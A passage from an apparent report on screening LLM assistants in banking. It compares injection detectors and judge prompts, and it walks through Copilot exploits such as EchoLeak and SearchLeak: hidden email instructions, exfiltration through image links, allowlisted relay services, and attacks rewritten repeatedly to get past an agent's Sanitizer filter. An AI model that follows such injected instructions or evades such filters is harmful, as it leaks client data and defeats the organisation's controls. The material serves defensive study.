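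The most flexible filter is a second LLM used as a judge. The application gives it the text and asks whether it contains an injection, leaks client data or breaks some other rule. FINOS describes judges trained specially for this, and suggests that a bank with unusual confidential material could train its own. A general LLM with suitable instructions can also do the job, but the wording of those instructions has a large effect. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares four versions of a judge's prompt on about 10,000 texts. Detection of indirect injections ranged from 11% with 1.4% false positives to 93% with 18.9% false positives. An auditor can therefore learn very little from the fact that a bank uses an LLM as a judge unless the bank also records the exact prompt.

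The firewall screens text in a separate call instead of telling the assistant itself to watch for attacks. FINOS warns that instructions in the operator's part of the prompt are not a robust control, because attackers can often get round them. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, provides some evidence for a separate call. In 74% of the cases where one of the 15 models tested followed an injection during a task, the same model flagged that injection when asked only to classify the page, possibly because it had no other job to do with the text. In the other 26%, the separate call failed too. The judge is also an LLM reading hostile text, so an attacker can address instructions to it.

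### Injection detection and policy checks

An injection detector detects attempts to take control of the model, while a policy check flags content that the bank doesn't allow, whoever caused it. The two overlap when an attack makes the model reveal a client's data, but each also covers cases the other doesn't.

A customer might ask a bank's chatbot whether to move their pension into shares. A perfect injection detector would let the question through because it contains no injection, but the answer may be investment advice that the bank is not authorised to give in that form. Red Hat uses a similar example to promote a guardrail product, saying that an ordinary web firewall can't detect whether an assistant has given unsolicited investment advice where that is prohibited. Conversely, a document might contain a hidden instruction to recommend one of the bank's own mortgages over another. The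 model's answer could then pass every policy check even though an outsider chose its content.

Policy checks also need information that isn't in the text. An answer can give Mrs Hall's balance to her adviser, but giving it to another customer would breach confidentiality. The filter therefore needs the user's identity and role from the application. It also needs the role to check advice, since the bank may allow a qualified adviser to see an analysis that it would not show to a customer. For forbidden topics, a list of words is a poor substitute for a judge, because a rule against the word "shares" would also block a question about who shares a joint account.

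General moderation filters cover only part of what a bank needs to screen. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom sells filters, tested 33 filters and general LLMs. The best moderation filter caught 95% of harmful requests and flagged essentially none of the harmless ones. But the test left out borderline requests, and none of its 11 categories of harm, such as hate speech and self-harm, is specific to financial services. A bank would have to write and test its own rules on financial advice.

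In the same study, Waibl and colleagues asked the general LLMs acting as judges to look for harmful content, even in the injection tests, and none caught more than 69% of the injections. They acknowledge that a prompt about injection might have narrowed the gap with the specialised detectors. An injection that tells a model to approve a CV, for example, is not harmful in the way that a request for a weapon is.

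Some attacks are easier to spot in the answer than in the question. In *LLM Firewall Using Validator Agent for Prevention Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Podpora, Baranowski and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant for energy audits that runs on the organisation's own machines. One LLM writes the answer, and a second checks it for signs of injection, breaches of company policy, sensitive data and toxic language before the user sees it. They reason that an input filter can pass a harmless question when the attack is in a retrieved document, but the attack's effect may be obvious in the answer. If the adviser asked about a repayment charge and the answer includes a link to an unknown website, the checker can flag the answer without finding the hidden instruction. An answer with a plausible but false charge would be much harder to catch this way.

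### From a verdict to an action

A filter classifies text, and the bank has to decide how the firewall acts on the result. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) proposes one enforcement point for all of an organisation's LLM applications. The paper is by employees of NeuralTrust, which sells such products, and it presents a design without test results.

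The design has five layers. The network layer limits the number of requests and blocks abusive addresses. The access layer checks who the user is and what they may do. The syntactic layer examines the form of the text, and the semantic layer examines the meaning of a single message. The context layer examines the whole conversation to catch attacks spread over several messages that are each harmless alone. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues consider this layer the hardest to build because it often needs another LLM to read the history. They award one star per layer and recommend that regulated institutions work towards all five.

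Apart from allowing the text, the proposed firewall can take these actions:

- It can redact part of the text, such as another customer's account number, and pass on the rest.
- It can block the request or cut off the answer.
- It can redirect the user to a safe reply, such as an offer to arrange a call with an adviser.
- It can alert staff without stopping anything.
- It can send the case to a person for a decision.

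The right action depends on the score and on how much harm a mistake could do. A likely injection in a question about branch opening hours might deserve an alert, but the firewall should probably block a request with the same score if it would send client data outside the bank. Human review suits work that can wait, such as a draft letter to a customer, but in a live chat the customer may leave before anyone reviews the case.

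Output checks conflict with streaming, which displays an answer word by word as the model produces it. A filter can judge the whole answer only once it is complete. If the model produces 50 tokens a second, a 400-token answer takes eight seconds, and the user would see nothing until then. FINOS describes an alternative in which the application displays the answer immediately, checks it along the way, and cancels and removes it if there is a problem. By then, the user may already have read confidential information, such as a client's balance.

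A compromise is to hold back a short stretch of text. With a delay of 25 tokens, or half a second in this example, a filter could recognise an account number before any of it appeared, but it would miss investment advice that only becomes clear in a paragraph's final sentence. For output that may contain client data or advice, it seems better to make people wait for the full answer. A supplier's figures may also omit this delay. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues measure the time a firewall adds before the model begins its answer, which excludes any delay the output filters add afterwards.

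Filters can also crash, run out of time or return unusable output. If the firewall then lets everything through, it "fails open", and an attacker could bypass it by overloading the filter. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues instead recommend stricter rules or human review when filters degrade, safe defaults for sensitive tools, and a clear alert to the operators. For the mortgage assistant, a safe default might be to switch off generated answers and show the adviser only the pages of the fee schedule that the search found.

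This matters in normal operation too. In the injection tests by Waibl and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a verdict on only 1,336 of 2,228 prompts. The researchers excluded the missing verdicts from the detection rate. That is a fair way to compare models, but a bank has to handle every customer's question, so it needs a rule for prompts on which the judge gives no verdict.

### Why most alarms are false

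Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 prompts a day and 10 of them are attacks. The filter detects 90% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches nine attacks and misses one. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless prompts, or about 100. Staff get about 109 alarms, of which 9 are real, which is about 8%. In general,

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of prompts that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate.

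If the false-positive rate falls to 0.1%, there are about 10 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real attacks rises to about 47%. Improving detection raises this share much less, since a filter that caught all 10 attacks but still had 1% false positives would bring it only to about 9%. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, reviewing takes about nine hours a day with the original filter and about an hour and a half with the 0.1% filter.

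Shire and Kim did the same calculation for their trained classifier. They found that 89% of its alarms would be real if one prompt in ten were an attack, but only 7% if one in 1,000 were. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), attacks make up 2% of cases, which is still far more than most banks would expect. One of the paper's detectors scores a random attack higher than a random harmless case 88% of the time, but at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it produces 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

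The calculation also depends on what counts as one text. If a RAG prompt contains a question and five chunks, the firewall screens six texts. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. The assistant would then stop or flag nearly 600 harmless prompts a day. A bank comparing products should therefore ask whether the false-positive rate is per chunk or per request.

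### What a second filter adds

A bank can use a second filter to reduce either false alarms or missed attacks, but reducing one increases the other. To reduce false alarms, the firewall acts only if both filters flag a text. Suppose the second filter confirms 90% of the nine true alarms and 5% of the 100 false ones. That leaves about eight true alarms and five false ones, so more than 60% of the remaining alarms are true. However, the system now misses about two attacks a day instead of one.

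To reduce missed attacks, the firewall acts if either filter flags the text. If one filter misses 20% of attacks and the other misses 30%, it is tempting to multiply the two and say that 6% get through. This is correct only if the filters fail independently. The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Filter A might miss 20 of 100 attacks and filter B 30. If their failures are independent, B misses 30% of the 20 that A missed, so six get past both. But if those 20 are all written in a language that neither filter handles well, B may miss every one of them, in which case all 20 get through and B adds no protection. The two miss rates don't show which case applies, so the bank has to run both filters on the same attacks and count how many get past both.

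Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, extend this arithmetic to several layers. They chose the detection rates for illustration, so the results are not measurements of any product. They assume that the LLM refuses 60% of direct injections, an input filter stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%. The share that gets through is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%. They also simulated 2,000 requests of each type and got nearly the same results as the formula, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether the assumed rates are realistic.

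The simulation is more useful for showing which controls cannot help with which problems. With the model alone, 80% of indirect injections get through. An input filter that checks only the user's question lowers this to 76%, because the attack is in a retrieved document. Adding the output filter lowers it to 42%. Darapaneni and colleagues reduce it to about 4% by adding a design with two LLMs, in which one reads untrusted documents but has no permissions, and the other has permissions but receives only a structured summary. Unauthorised retrieval passes all the text filters in the simulation, and only access control on the documents stops it.

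With the input and output filters in place, the simulation also blocks 4.9% of harmless requests. At that rate, an assistant that receives 10,000 harmless prompts a day would block about 490 of them.

Darapaneni and colleagues name three ways independence fails. A judge from the same model family as the assistant may be vulnerable to the same text. Input and output filters may both be unable to process the same language, such as Telugu written in Latin letters. In the two-LLM design, the summary one model passes to the other can carry an attack. A bank is therefore better off with filters that work in different ways, such as a pattern rule, a classifier and a judge from another company, than with three versions of the same classifier. This makes shared failures less likely, although a new kind of attack may still get past all three.

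### Measurements of current filters

The comparison by Waibl and colleagues is useful to a buyer because it measures detection, false positives, delay and cost together. Their injection test uses two public collections with 2,228 prompts, 1,766 of them harmless. The table gives 95% intervals for the detection and false-positive rates. The delay and cost figures are averages that also include the study's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules.

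| Filter | Type | Attacks detected | False positives | Delay | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Hosted detector | 94–97% | 12–16% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| PIGuard | Detector on own machine | 90–94% | 0.1–0.5% | 0.21 s | $0.07 |
| LLM Guard | Detector on own machine | 59–67% | 0.1–1.0% | 0.02 s | $0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General LLM | 66–73% | 1.7–3.6% | 2.46 s | $0.14 |
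| GPT-5.2 | General LLM | 63–70% | 1.4–3.3% | 1.25 s | $1.05 |

At 10,000 prompts a day, even GPT-5.2 would cost only about $10. Staff time for reviewing false alarms would cost far more, so price per prompt is a poor basis for choosing a filter. Delay matters more, and it grows with the length of the text. PIGuard took about 0.03 seconds on most of the test collections but 1.1 seconds on one with long prompts. A bank's prompts are likely to be long because they include several retrieved chunks. OpenAI has released newer models than GPT-5.2, but newer or larger models in the study mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks.

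The ranking changes for jailbreaks. Lakera Guard caught 95% of them but flagged 82% of the harmless prompts, while GPT-5.2 caught about 90% and flagged 16%. Waibl and colleagues count a harmless request as harmless even if it comes in the form of a jailbreak, so the 82% may overstate the problem for a bank, which might want to block a customer who uses a jailbreak even if the request is only for a recipe.

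LLM Guard, which FINOS lists among its suggested tools, performs very differently from test to test. In the table, it catches more than half of injections with at most 1% false positives. On a harder collection in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), where harmless prompts contain language typical of attacks, it caught 0.3% of attacks with false positives held to 5%, and none with false positives held to 1%. The ProtectAI classifier, also on the FINOS list, caught 86% of attacks in Shire and Kim's main test, but only 8% of the indirect injections in *When Benchmarks Lie*, with 4.2% false positives. In that second study, a rival classifier from the company Deepset caught nearly all the injections but also flagged 82% of harmless text.

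Suppliers' own tests need more caution, since the supplier chooses the test and often the settings. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own product, describes several classifiers with a slower second stage for some prompts. It reports a median delay of 53 milliseconds, but 5% of requests took 571 milliseconds or more. The evaluation sensibly uses one threshold for all benchmarks and acknowledges that the benchmark texts may have been in the underlying models' training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), also a test by the product's developers, reports that the model detected 88% of English injections and had a median delay of 14.3 milliseconds. The same model took 32.75 milliseconds in another configuration, so delays from different suppliers' reports are hardly comparable.

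Overlap between training and test data could also affect independent studies, because developers can train on any public dataset. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which re-evaluates detectors for LLM agents, advises buyers to check for overlap and to prefer test data that can't have been in the detector's training set. It also finds that the format of a text alone changes the false-positive rate, so a trial on ordinary prose is a poor guide to how a detector will perform on web pages or database results. A bank could run a new filter in alert-only mode on its own questions, fee schedules and customer letters for a few weeks, and count how many it would have blocked. That would give a realistic false-positive rate but not a realistic detection rate, because filters do worse against attackers who adapt to them than against the fixed attacks in benchmarks.

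## Microsoft 365 Copilot: filters and access limits in a deployed assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the LLM assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. It had 15 million paid seats in early 2026, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Security researchers have tested it as an adaptive attacker would, trying one approach after another until something worked. Its controls have failed both under attack and when no one was attacking.

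### What the assistant can read

Copilot uses RAG to answer an employee's questions from the organisation's Microsoft data. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, says it can search the employee's mailbox, stored files, Teams chats and the organisation's SharePoint sites, which are shared document libraries. It searches with the employee's own permissions, so it should not return a file the employee couldn't open.

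The permission check protects confidential files only if the permissions are set correctly. Suppose a complaints manager at Mrs Hall's bank shared a folder with the whole organisation because that was quicker than naming six colleagues. The folder contains a letter about Mrs Hall's illness. For four years any employee could have opened it, but hardly anyone knew it was there. When a mortgage adviser asks Copilot to summarise what the bank knows about Mrs Hall, the search finds the letter, the permission check allows it, and the summary includes her illness.

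Collab365's *SearchLeak pushes Copilot permission cleanup up the list* makes a similar point about overshared libraries, which often went unnoticed until someone searched for them. With an ordinary search, the adviser would have had to choose the right search terms and open the letter. Copilot does both, so an old permissions mistake that was mostly harmless now leads to a disclosure.

Patient Safety Learning's *Copilot has arrived in the NHS* includes an account by a patient safety manager in Britain's health service who panicked when they found that Copilot could access confidential files. It is hard to know how common such oversharing is. Bastion's *Microsoft Copilot Is Reading Your Confidential Emails* gives an average of 802,000 files at risk per organisation, but this is a vendor's figure and depends heavily on what counts as "at risk".

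The NHS's *Guidance for IG professionals* relies on access roles that match each person's duties, specific and narrow prompts, and the deletion or review of records past their retention period to minimise data. An organisation can enforce the roles and the deletion centrally, but it depends on users to keep every prompt narrow, and an adviser who wants a quick overview of a customer has a good reason to ask a broad question.

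### Hidden sites, labels and rules

Correcting years of permissions takes a long time, so Microsoft also provides ways to keep material out of Copilot. Restricted Content Discovery hides chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot. Microsoft has also offered Restricted SharePoint Search, which limits organisation-wide search to sites that administrators list.

Where it can, a regulated organisation should use a list of approved sites rather than hide sensitive ones, because mistakes in an approved list are more likely to be noticed. If administrators forget to approve a useful site, answers will lack information and users are likely to report it. But if they forget to hide a sensitive site, Copilot can still read it, and probably nobody will complain. The approved list does make the assistant less useful at first.

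A sensitivity label is a mark such as "Confidential" on an individual email or file, and its effect on Copilot varies by application. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, labelled content can be excluded from Copilot in certain Office applications but remain available to it in Teams and Copilot Chat. Staff who see the label could easily assume that it keeps the content from Copilot in every application.

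Administrators can add a data-loss-prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from processing any email, Office document or PDF with a given label. The Office 365 IT Pros article tests this with a labelled message about a fictitious "Project Bunny". When asked about the project, Copilot Chat replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The rule kept the text out of the answer, but the reply still confirmed that a confidential message existed. If the project were an unannounced takeover and the message were overshared, that confirmation could itself be a leak.

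### Labelled emails that the rule did not stop

On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails despite such a rule. Microsoft confirmed the fault in a service notice dated 3 February. A "code issue" let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders even when they carried a confidential label. Other folders did not appear to be affected. By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix. It is not clear from the notice whether the fault had always existed or came with a later change, so it may have begun before 21 January.

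The software did not enforce the rule in two folders, although the administrators had written it and the staff had applied the labels. No attack was involved. Office 365 IT Pros points out that confidential messages normally end up in Sent Items, so this should have been an easy case to test before release.

Microsoft told the BBC, in a statement reproduced by DIGIT, that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact" but that the behaviour was not what it intended. The notice also appeared on a support site for NHS staff in England. According to a version of the report republished by Ada Derana, the NHS told the BBC that the contents of any such emails would have stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information was exposed.

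These statements are about who could see the emails, and they are reassuring on that point because users were getting summaries of their own messages. But the rule is also meant to keep labelled text out of the model's prompt. For example, a doctor might send a colleague a labelled email about a patient and later ask Copilot to draft an update for the whole department. If the email is in the prompt, details from it can end up in the draft, and the doctor may not notice them before sending it. A hospital that had told its regulator that Copilot never processed labelled emails would also have been wrong for at least two weeks.

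Customers can't inspect Microsoft's code, but they can repeat the Project Bunny test. An administrator could put a labelled message in every mail folder, each naming a different invented project, and ask Copilot about each name once a week. This would have revealed the fault without exposing any real data.

### EchoLeak: how an outside email reached company data

EchoLeak was a flaw that let an outsider steal data from Copilot by sending an email. Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The public record, CVE-2025-32711, followed on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

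The email contained instructions for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the search could retrieve the email together with internal documents. The model would then follow the instructions and put confidential information from the prompt into the web address of an image in its answer. Browsers load images automatically, so displaying the answer sent the information out. Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click anything, although they did have to use Copilot.

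Several controls stood between the email and the data. The table draws on Ravia's account and on *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). The assumptions it lists are partly inferred from how the controls worked.

| Control | What it assumed | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Only employees can use Copilot | Outsiders cannot put text in front of the model | Anyone can email an employee, and Copilot reads the mailbox |
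| A classifier screens for injections | Injected instructions look like commands to an AI | The email was worded as a request to its human recipient |
| A filter removes outside links from answers | The filter recognises every way of writing a link | It missed a less common notation |
| The browser loads images only from listed domains | Listed domains will not pass data on | A Microsoft Teams service on the list fetched outside addresses on request |
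| Copilot shows its sources | The user can see which documents shaped an answer | The email told the model not to mention it |

The classifier had the hardest task because business emails are full of instructions, such as requests to compile figures or keep something confidential. A filter strict enough to catch every disguised injection would probably flag many of these emails. Ravia also says that such classifiers are hard to train because good collections of real injections are scarce. The link filter failed because it covered too few notations, and the domain list failed because it trusted a service that could relay requests. Once programmers know about these more ordinary flaws, they can correct them exactly.

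Multiplying the controls' miss rates would underestimate this risk even if the layers failed independently, because the researchers found a way past one control, saw what stopped them next, and worked on that. An attacker who can do this needs only one weakness in each layer, even one that an ordinary attack would rarely hit by chance.

The missing source reference matters especially in a regulated setting, because users and auditors may treat the references as a record of where an answer came from. In EchoLeak, the suspect email could influence that record. An application can avoid this by logging which chunks the search returned before the model sees them. Such a log would not have stopped the theft, but it would have helped investigators identify the email.

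Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. They write that Microsoft now removes embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content. They add that the patches reportedly included new options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. According to Ravia, administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack before the fix.

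There is no public evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a real organisation. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and Reddy and Gujral found no reports of exploitation. The word "real-world" in their paper's subtitle means the attack worked on a product in use. Microsoft is in the best position to know, because the data would have passed through its services, but outsiders cannot check its conclusion, and an affected employee would have seen at most a broken image.

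### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

EchoLeak depended on three conditions: Copilot had access to private data, it read text from an untrusted person, and its answer could cause data to leave the organisation. Willison, a software developer who commented on Ravia's article, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

This kind of theft fails if any one of three things is missing: private data to steal, untrusted text that carries the attacker's instructions to the model, or a way to send the data out. If only the last is missing, the model may still follow the instructions and gather the secrets, but they stay on the employee's screen. The employee could still be harmed, because an injected instruction can make an answer false without sending any data out.

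Most of Copilot's controls only reduce one of the three conditions.

| Control | Condition it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Correct permissions and hidden sites | Private data | Everything the employee needs for the job |
| A DLP rule for labelled items | Private data | Sensitive items that nobody labelled |
| An injection classifier | Untrusted text | Attacks that resemble normal correspondence |
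| Exclusion of external emails | Untrusted text | Web pages, uploaded files and other outside text |
| Link removal and a list of domains | A way out | Links the filter misses and listed services that relay data |

The exclusion of external emails is the newest of these. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that administrators would be able to stop Copilot from citing, summarising or otherwise using emails from outside or untrusted domains. The control is off by default. A preview was due in June 2026. In November, Microsoft moved the start of general release from late January 2027 to June 2027, two years after EchoLeak became public.

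This would have kept the EchoLeak email out of the prompt however it was worded, but it would also keep out every email from Mrs Hall. A bank could reasonably turn it on for its treasury department, where outside messages may matter less to Copilot's work, but could find it unusable in customer service. Microsoft's notice doesn't explain what happens when an employee forwards an outside email to a colleague, since the sender is then internal but the text came from outside.

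Reddy and Gujral suggest a less drastic approach, in which the application marks external text with tags and tells the model never to follow commands inside them. They think this kind of hard separation could have blocked EchoLeak. But the tags are part of the prompt, and the model may still follow the text between them, for the reasons Pant and colleagues give. Reddy and Gujral also say that external emails should never share a prompt with internal documents, which is a much stronger safeguard because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

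Ravia wants controls that look for what the attack does. He calls EchoLeak an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. A control could look for an outside email that refers to other material in the prompt, however the email is worded. Ravia's company sells a guardrail based on this idea, and his article gives no detection or false-positive rates for it.

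For an internal assistant, the route by which data could leave may be the easiest condition to remove. Employees need private data and often need outside correspondence, but they seldom need answers that load images from the internet. The application could display the model's output as plain text and build links to internal documents itself from the search results. The assistant would also have to lack tools that send messages or open web addresses, which is a greater loss as these products take on more tasks.

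### Whether the fixes were general

A year after EchoLeak, the security company Varonis stole data from Copilot in tests by a different route. Its report *SearchLeak*, published on 15 June 2026, describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that required the user to click one link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address but carried text that Copilot treated as the user's own prompt. Excluding external emails from Copilot would not have been enough to stop the attack, because the attacker could send the link through any chat service.

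The data left by a route similar to EchoLeak's. Microsoft had a control that turned risky formatting in an answer into harmless text, but it ran only when the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it streamed and requested an image before the control ran. With streaming, a late output check can therefore fail even if the user reads nothing confidential. The request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the list of permitted domains and fetched the attacker's address. Varonis recommends cleaning output at the moment of display and checking the list for any service that fetches addresses supplied by users.

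Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026) is the advisory on SearchLeak. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 6.5, and said it had fully fixed the flaw and nobody had exploited it.

In August, the security company Rubrik presented another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which uploading a document could let an attacker take over the user's chat session. Joe Hladik, who leads Rubrik's research team, said in an interview for SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026) that the team had also broken out of Copilot's sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and reached Microsoft's underlying infrastructure. This potentially exposed customers' SharePoint and OneDrive files. Microsoft has patched the flaw. Rubrik sponsored the interview, and the account of the flaw's severity comes from Hladik,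 whose team found it.

Two other fixes that month concerned related products. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a one-click flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version, that could send data out through the assistant's web-fetching function. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft published its advisory on 18 August 2026, with a severity score of 8.8 and no known exploitation. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* reports that Microsoft confirmed a fix on 19 August for a flaw in Copilot Cowork, an agent in Microsoft 365, that let malicious code get past the agent's network restrictions.

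Microsoft repaired each reported flaw, but these cases suggest that it had not removed the general weakness. EchoLeak used Teams as a relay and SearchLeak used Bing, so closing the first relay did not reliably block others. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* reaches a similar conclusion about the lists of permitted domains, which differ between the places where Copilot runs and are often too broad. Some entries contain what seem to be the names of individual employees' accounts. Microsoft controls these lists, so a bank that uses Copilot cannot shorten them. The bank can instead limit what Copilot may read, so that a stolen session exposes only what that employee has permission to read, excluding hidden sites and anything that working DLP rules block.

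## An experiment with two filters around an agent's tools

An agent is an LLM that calls tools, such as a search function, an email account or a database. It reads each tool's result, then calls another tool or gives its final answer. Hidden instructions are more dangerous in an agent than in an assistant that only answers questions. EchoLeak needed an image link to get data out of Copilot, but an agent with an email tool could send the data directly.

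One possible defence is to filter everything that passes between the agent and its tools. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested two such filters and got almost perfect security scores. They then argued that the benchmarks were too easy, and found attacks that got through the filters.

### One filter for requests and one for results

Both filters are ordinary LLMs with a short set of instructions, so they need no special training. Before each request goes to a tool, the Minimizer uses the user's task and the tool's description to remove from it any information the tool does not need. The Sanitizer rewrites what the tool returns, leaving out any text meant to make the agent do something unrelated to the user's task.

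Suppose an adviser asks an agent to book an appointment with Mrs Hall about early repayment, at a time that suits her.

1. The agent asks the document store for Mrs Hall's recent letters. The request contains only her customer number, so the Minimizer leaves it alone.
2. The store returns two letters. In one, Mrs Hall writes that she is free on Tuesday mornings and mentions her illness. The other contains a hidden instruction to email her file to an outside address. The Sanitizer removes the instruction but keeps the illness, because its own instructions tell it not to remove personal data.
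3. The agent writes a calendar request with Mrs Hall's name, the time, her mortgage balance and a note about her illness. The Minimizer removes the balance and the note.
4. The calendar confirms the booking. The Sanitizer checks this text too, since an outsider could have hidden an instruction in a calendar entry.

The Minimizer limits what tools receive but not what the agent receives, so the illness still enters the agent's prompt in step 2. The Minimizer also has to determine what information is necessary. If Mrs Hall cannot climb stairs, the calendar request should include this so that someone reserves a ground-floor room, even though it is health data.

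### Attack success and completed tasks

The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and general office work. Combining the tasks with different attacks gives 949 security tests. The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the agent.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
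| None | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 86% | 67% | 28% |
| ProtectAI's injection classifier | 41% | 21% | 8% |
| CaMeL | 54% | 55% | 0% |
| Minimizer | 70% | 50% | 18% |
| Sanitizer | 68% | 69% | 0.02% |
| Both filters | 58% | 59% | 0% |

In CaMeL, a model writes a program for the task before it sees any untrusted text. The figures for CaMeL come from its developers because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not reproduce them. Repeating the user's request was also a weak defence in *AgentSentry* (2026), lowering GPT-4o's average attack success rate only from 26% to 19%.

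The Sanitizer provided almost all the protection. The Minimizer helped mainly against attempts to steal personal data, and adding it to the Sanitizer reduced task completion by another nine percentage points with almost no extra security. A bank might still want the Minimizer, because the benchmark doesn't measure the benefit of keeping irrelevant details, such as a note about an illness, out of a calendar.

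Without an attack, the Sanitizer lowered the completion rate from 83% to 68%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe it as preserving task performance, but that is true only under attack. Most of a bank's documents are harmless, so the lower completion rate would affect its staff every day. The agent completed on average about 15 of the 16 banking tasks with no filter, 12 with the Sanitizer and 10 with both filters.

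The loss may occur because an LLM that rewrites every result sometimes drops or changes a detail. False alarms seem less likely to explain it, because the Sanitizer's measured false-positive rate on AgentDojo was zero.

The Minimizer made a stranger mistake in one task, where the agent asked for the prices of four hotels it had found. The Minimizer treated only highly rated hotels as relevant and replaced the four names with famous hotels such as the Ritz Paris. A similar mistake in a bank could put the wrong customer number in a request. Ordinary code could prevent this by rejecting any value that was not in the agent's original request.

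*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed patterns to clean outgoing requests. It replaces access keys and other listed secrets with a marker, so it cannot invent a hotel, but fixed patterns cannot detect that an illness is irrelevant to a calendar entry. Before the agent calls any tool, the system also uses the user's task to draw up rules for which tools, files and network addresses the agent may use, and the user confirms them. Such rules could stop the agent from emailing Mrs Hall's file even if the Sanitizer missed the instruction.

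Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested the Sanitizer alone on three more benchmarks. With GPT-4o, it lowered the attack success rate from 56% to zero on τ-bench, which simulates customer service conversations, and the agent completed slightly more tasks than it did without the Sanitizer. The rate fell from 8% to 0.3% on InjecAgent, and from about two thirds to 16% on Agent Security Bench. On AgentDojo, the Sanitizer also kept the rate below 1% with one Llama and two Qwen models.

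The filters are slow because each check is another call to an LLM. Running the AgentDojo tasks without attacks took 511 seconds with no filter, 1,697 with the Sanitizer and 2,384 with both.

### Flaws in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found errors that made defences look worse than they were and others that made attacks look stronger. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injected text replaced information that the agent needed. One task was to pay a bill, but the injection had overwritten the amount and the account number, so even an agent that ignored the attack would fail. Another task was to send a colleague a summary. The scoring program required exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an agent that sent the right summary and one extra message failed. After the researchers corrected such problems, GPT-4o's completion rate with no defence rose from 61% to 72% under one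 type of attack.

Agent Security Bench had a more serious flaw. It added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent had not chosen them, and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers removed this step, the attack success rate on the undefended agent fell from about 70% to 9%. The benchmark also measured task completion by whether the agent had called the right tools, in any order, so one Llama model got a perfect score by calling every available tool. InjecAgent does not measure task completion at all, so a filter that deleted every tool result would get an excellent score.

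The attacks are also dated. Zhao and colleagues found that five recent models, without any added defence, resisted at least 92.78% of attacks on AgentDojo, InjecAgent and a third benchmark. The same models resisted an average of only 57% of attacks placed in a skill file, a set of instructions that an agent loads to learn a new task. ClawGuard raised this average to 87%. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that a new filter works unless the test also includes newer attacks.

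### Attacks designed to get past the Sanitizer

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also attacked their own filter. In one test, they wrote the injection in a rarely used script. The Sanitizer detected that the characters might contain a hidden message, but it translated them into plain English instead of deleting them. The agent then followed the translated instruction and booked a hotel the user had not asked for.

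They also ran a series of attacks in three stages, moving to the next stage only if the previous one failed. The first stage used a standard AgentDojo attack, and the second disguised the instruction as routine information. In the third, another LLM rewrote the attack up to ten times, using the Sanitizer's responses to improve it. The first two stages rarely got past the Sanitizer. The third did so more often, although Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe its successes as limited. In one successful attack, the Sanitizer removed an obvious decoy but kept the real instruction because it was labeled as a verified request from the user, and the Sanitizer had no way to check the label.

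An outsider who sends a letter to a bank would not normally see the filter's responses, but could practise on a copy of the same model with similar instructions.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts

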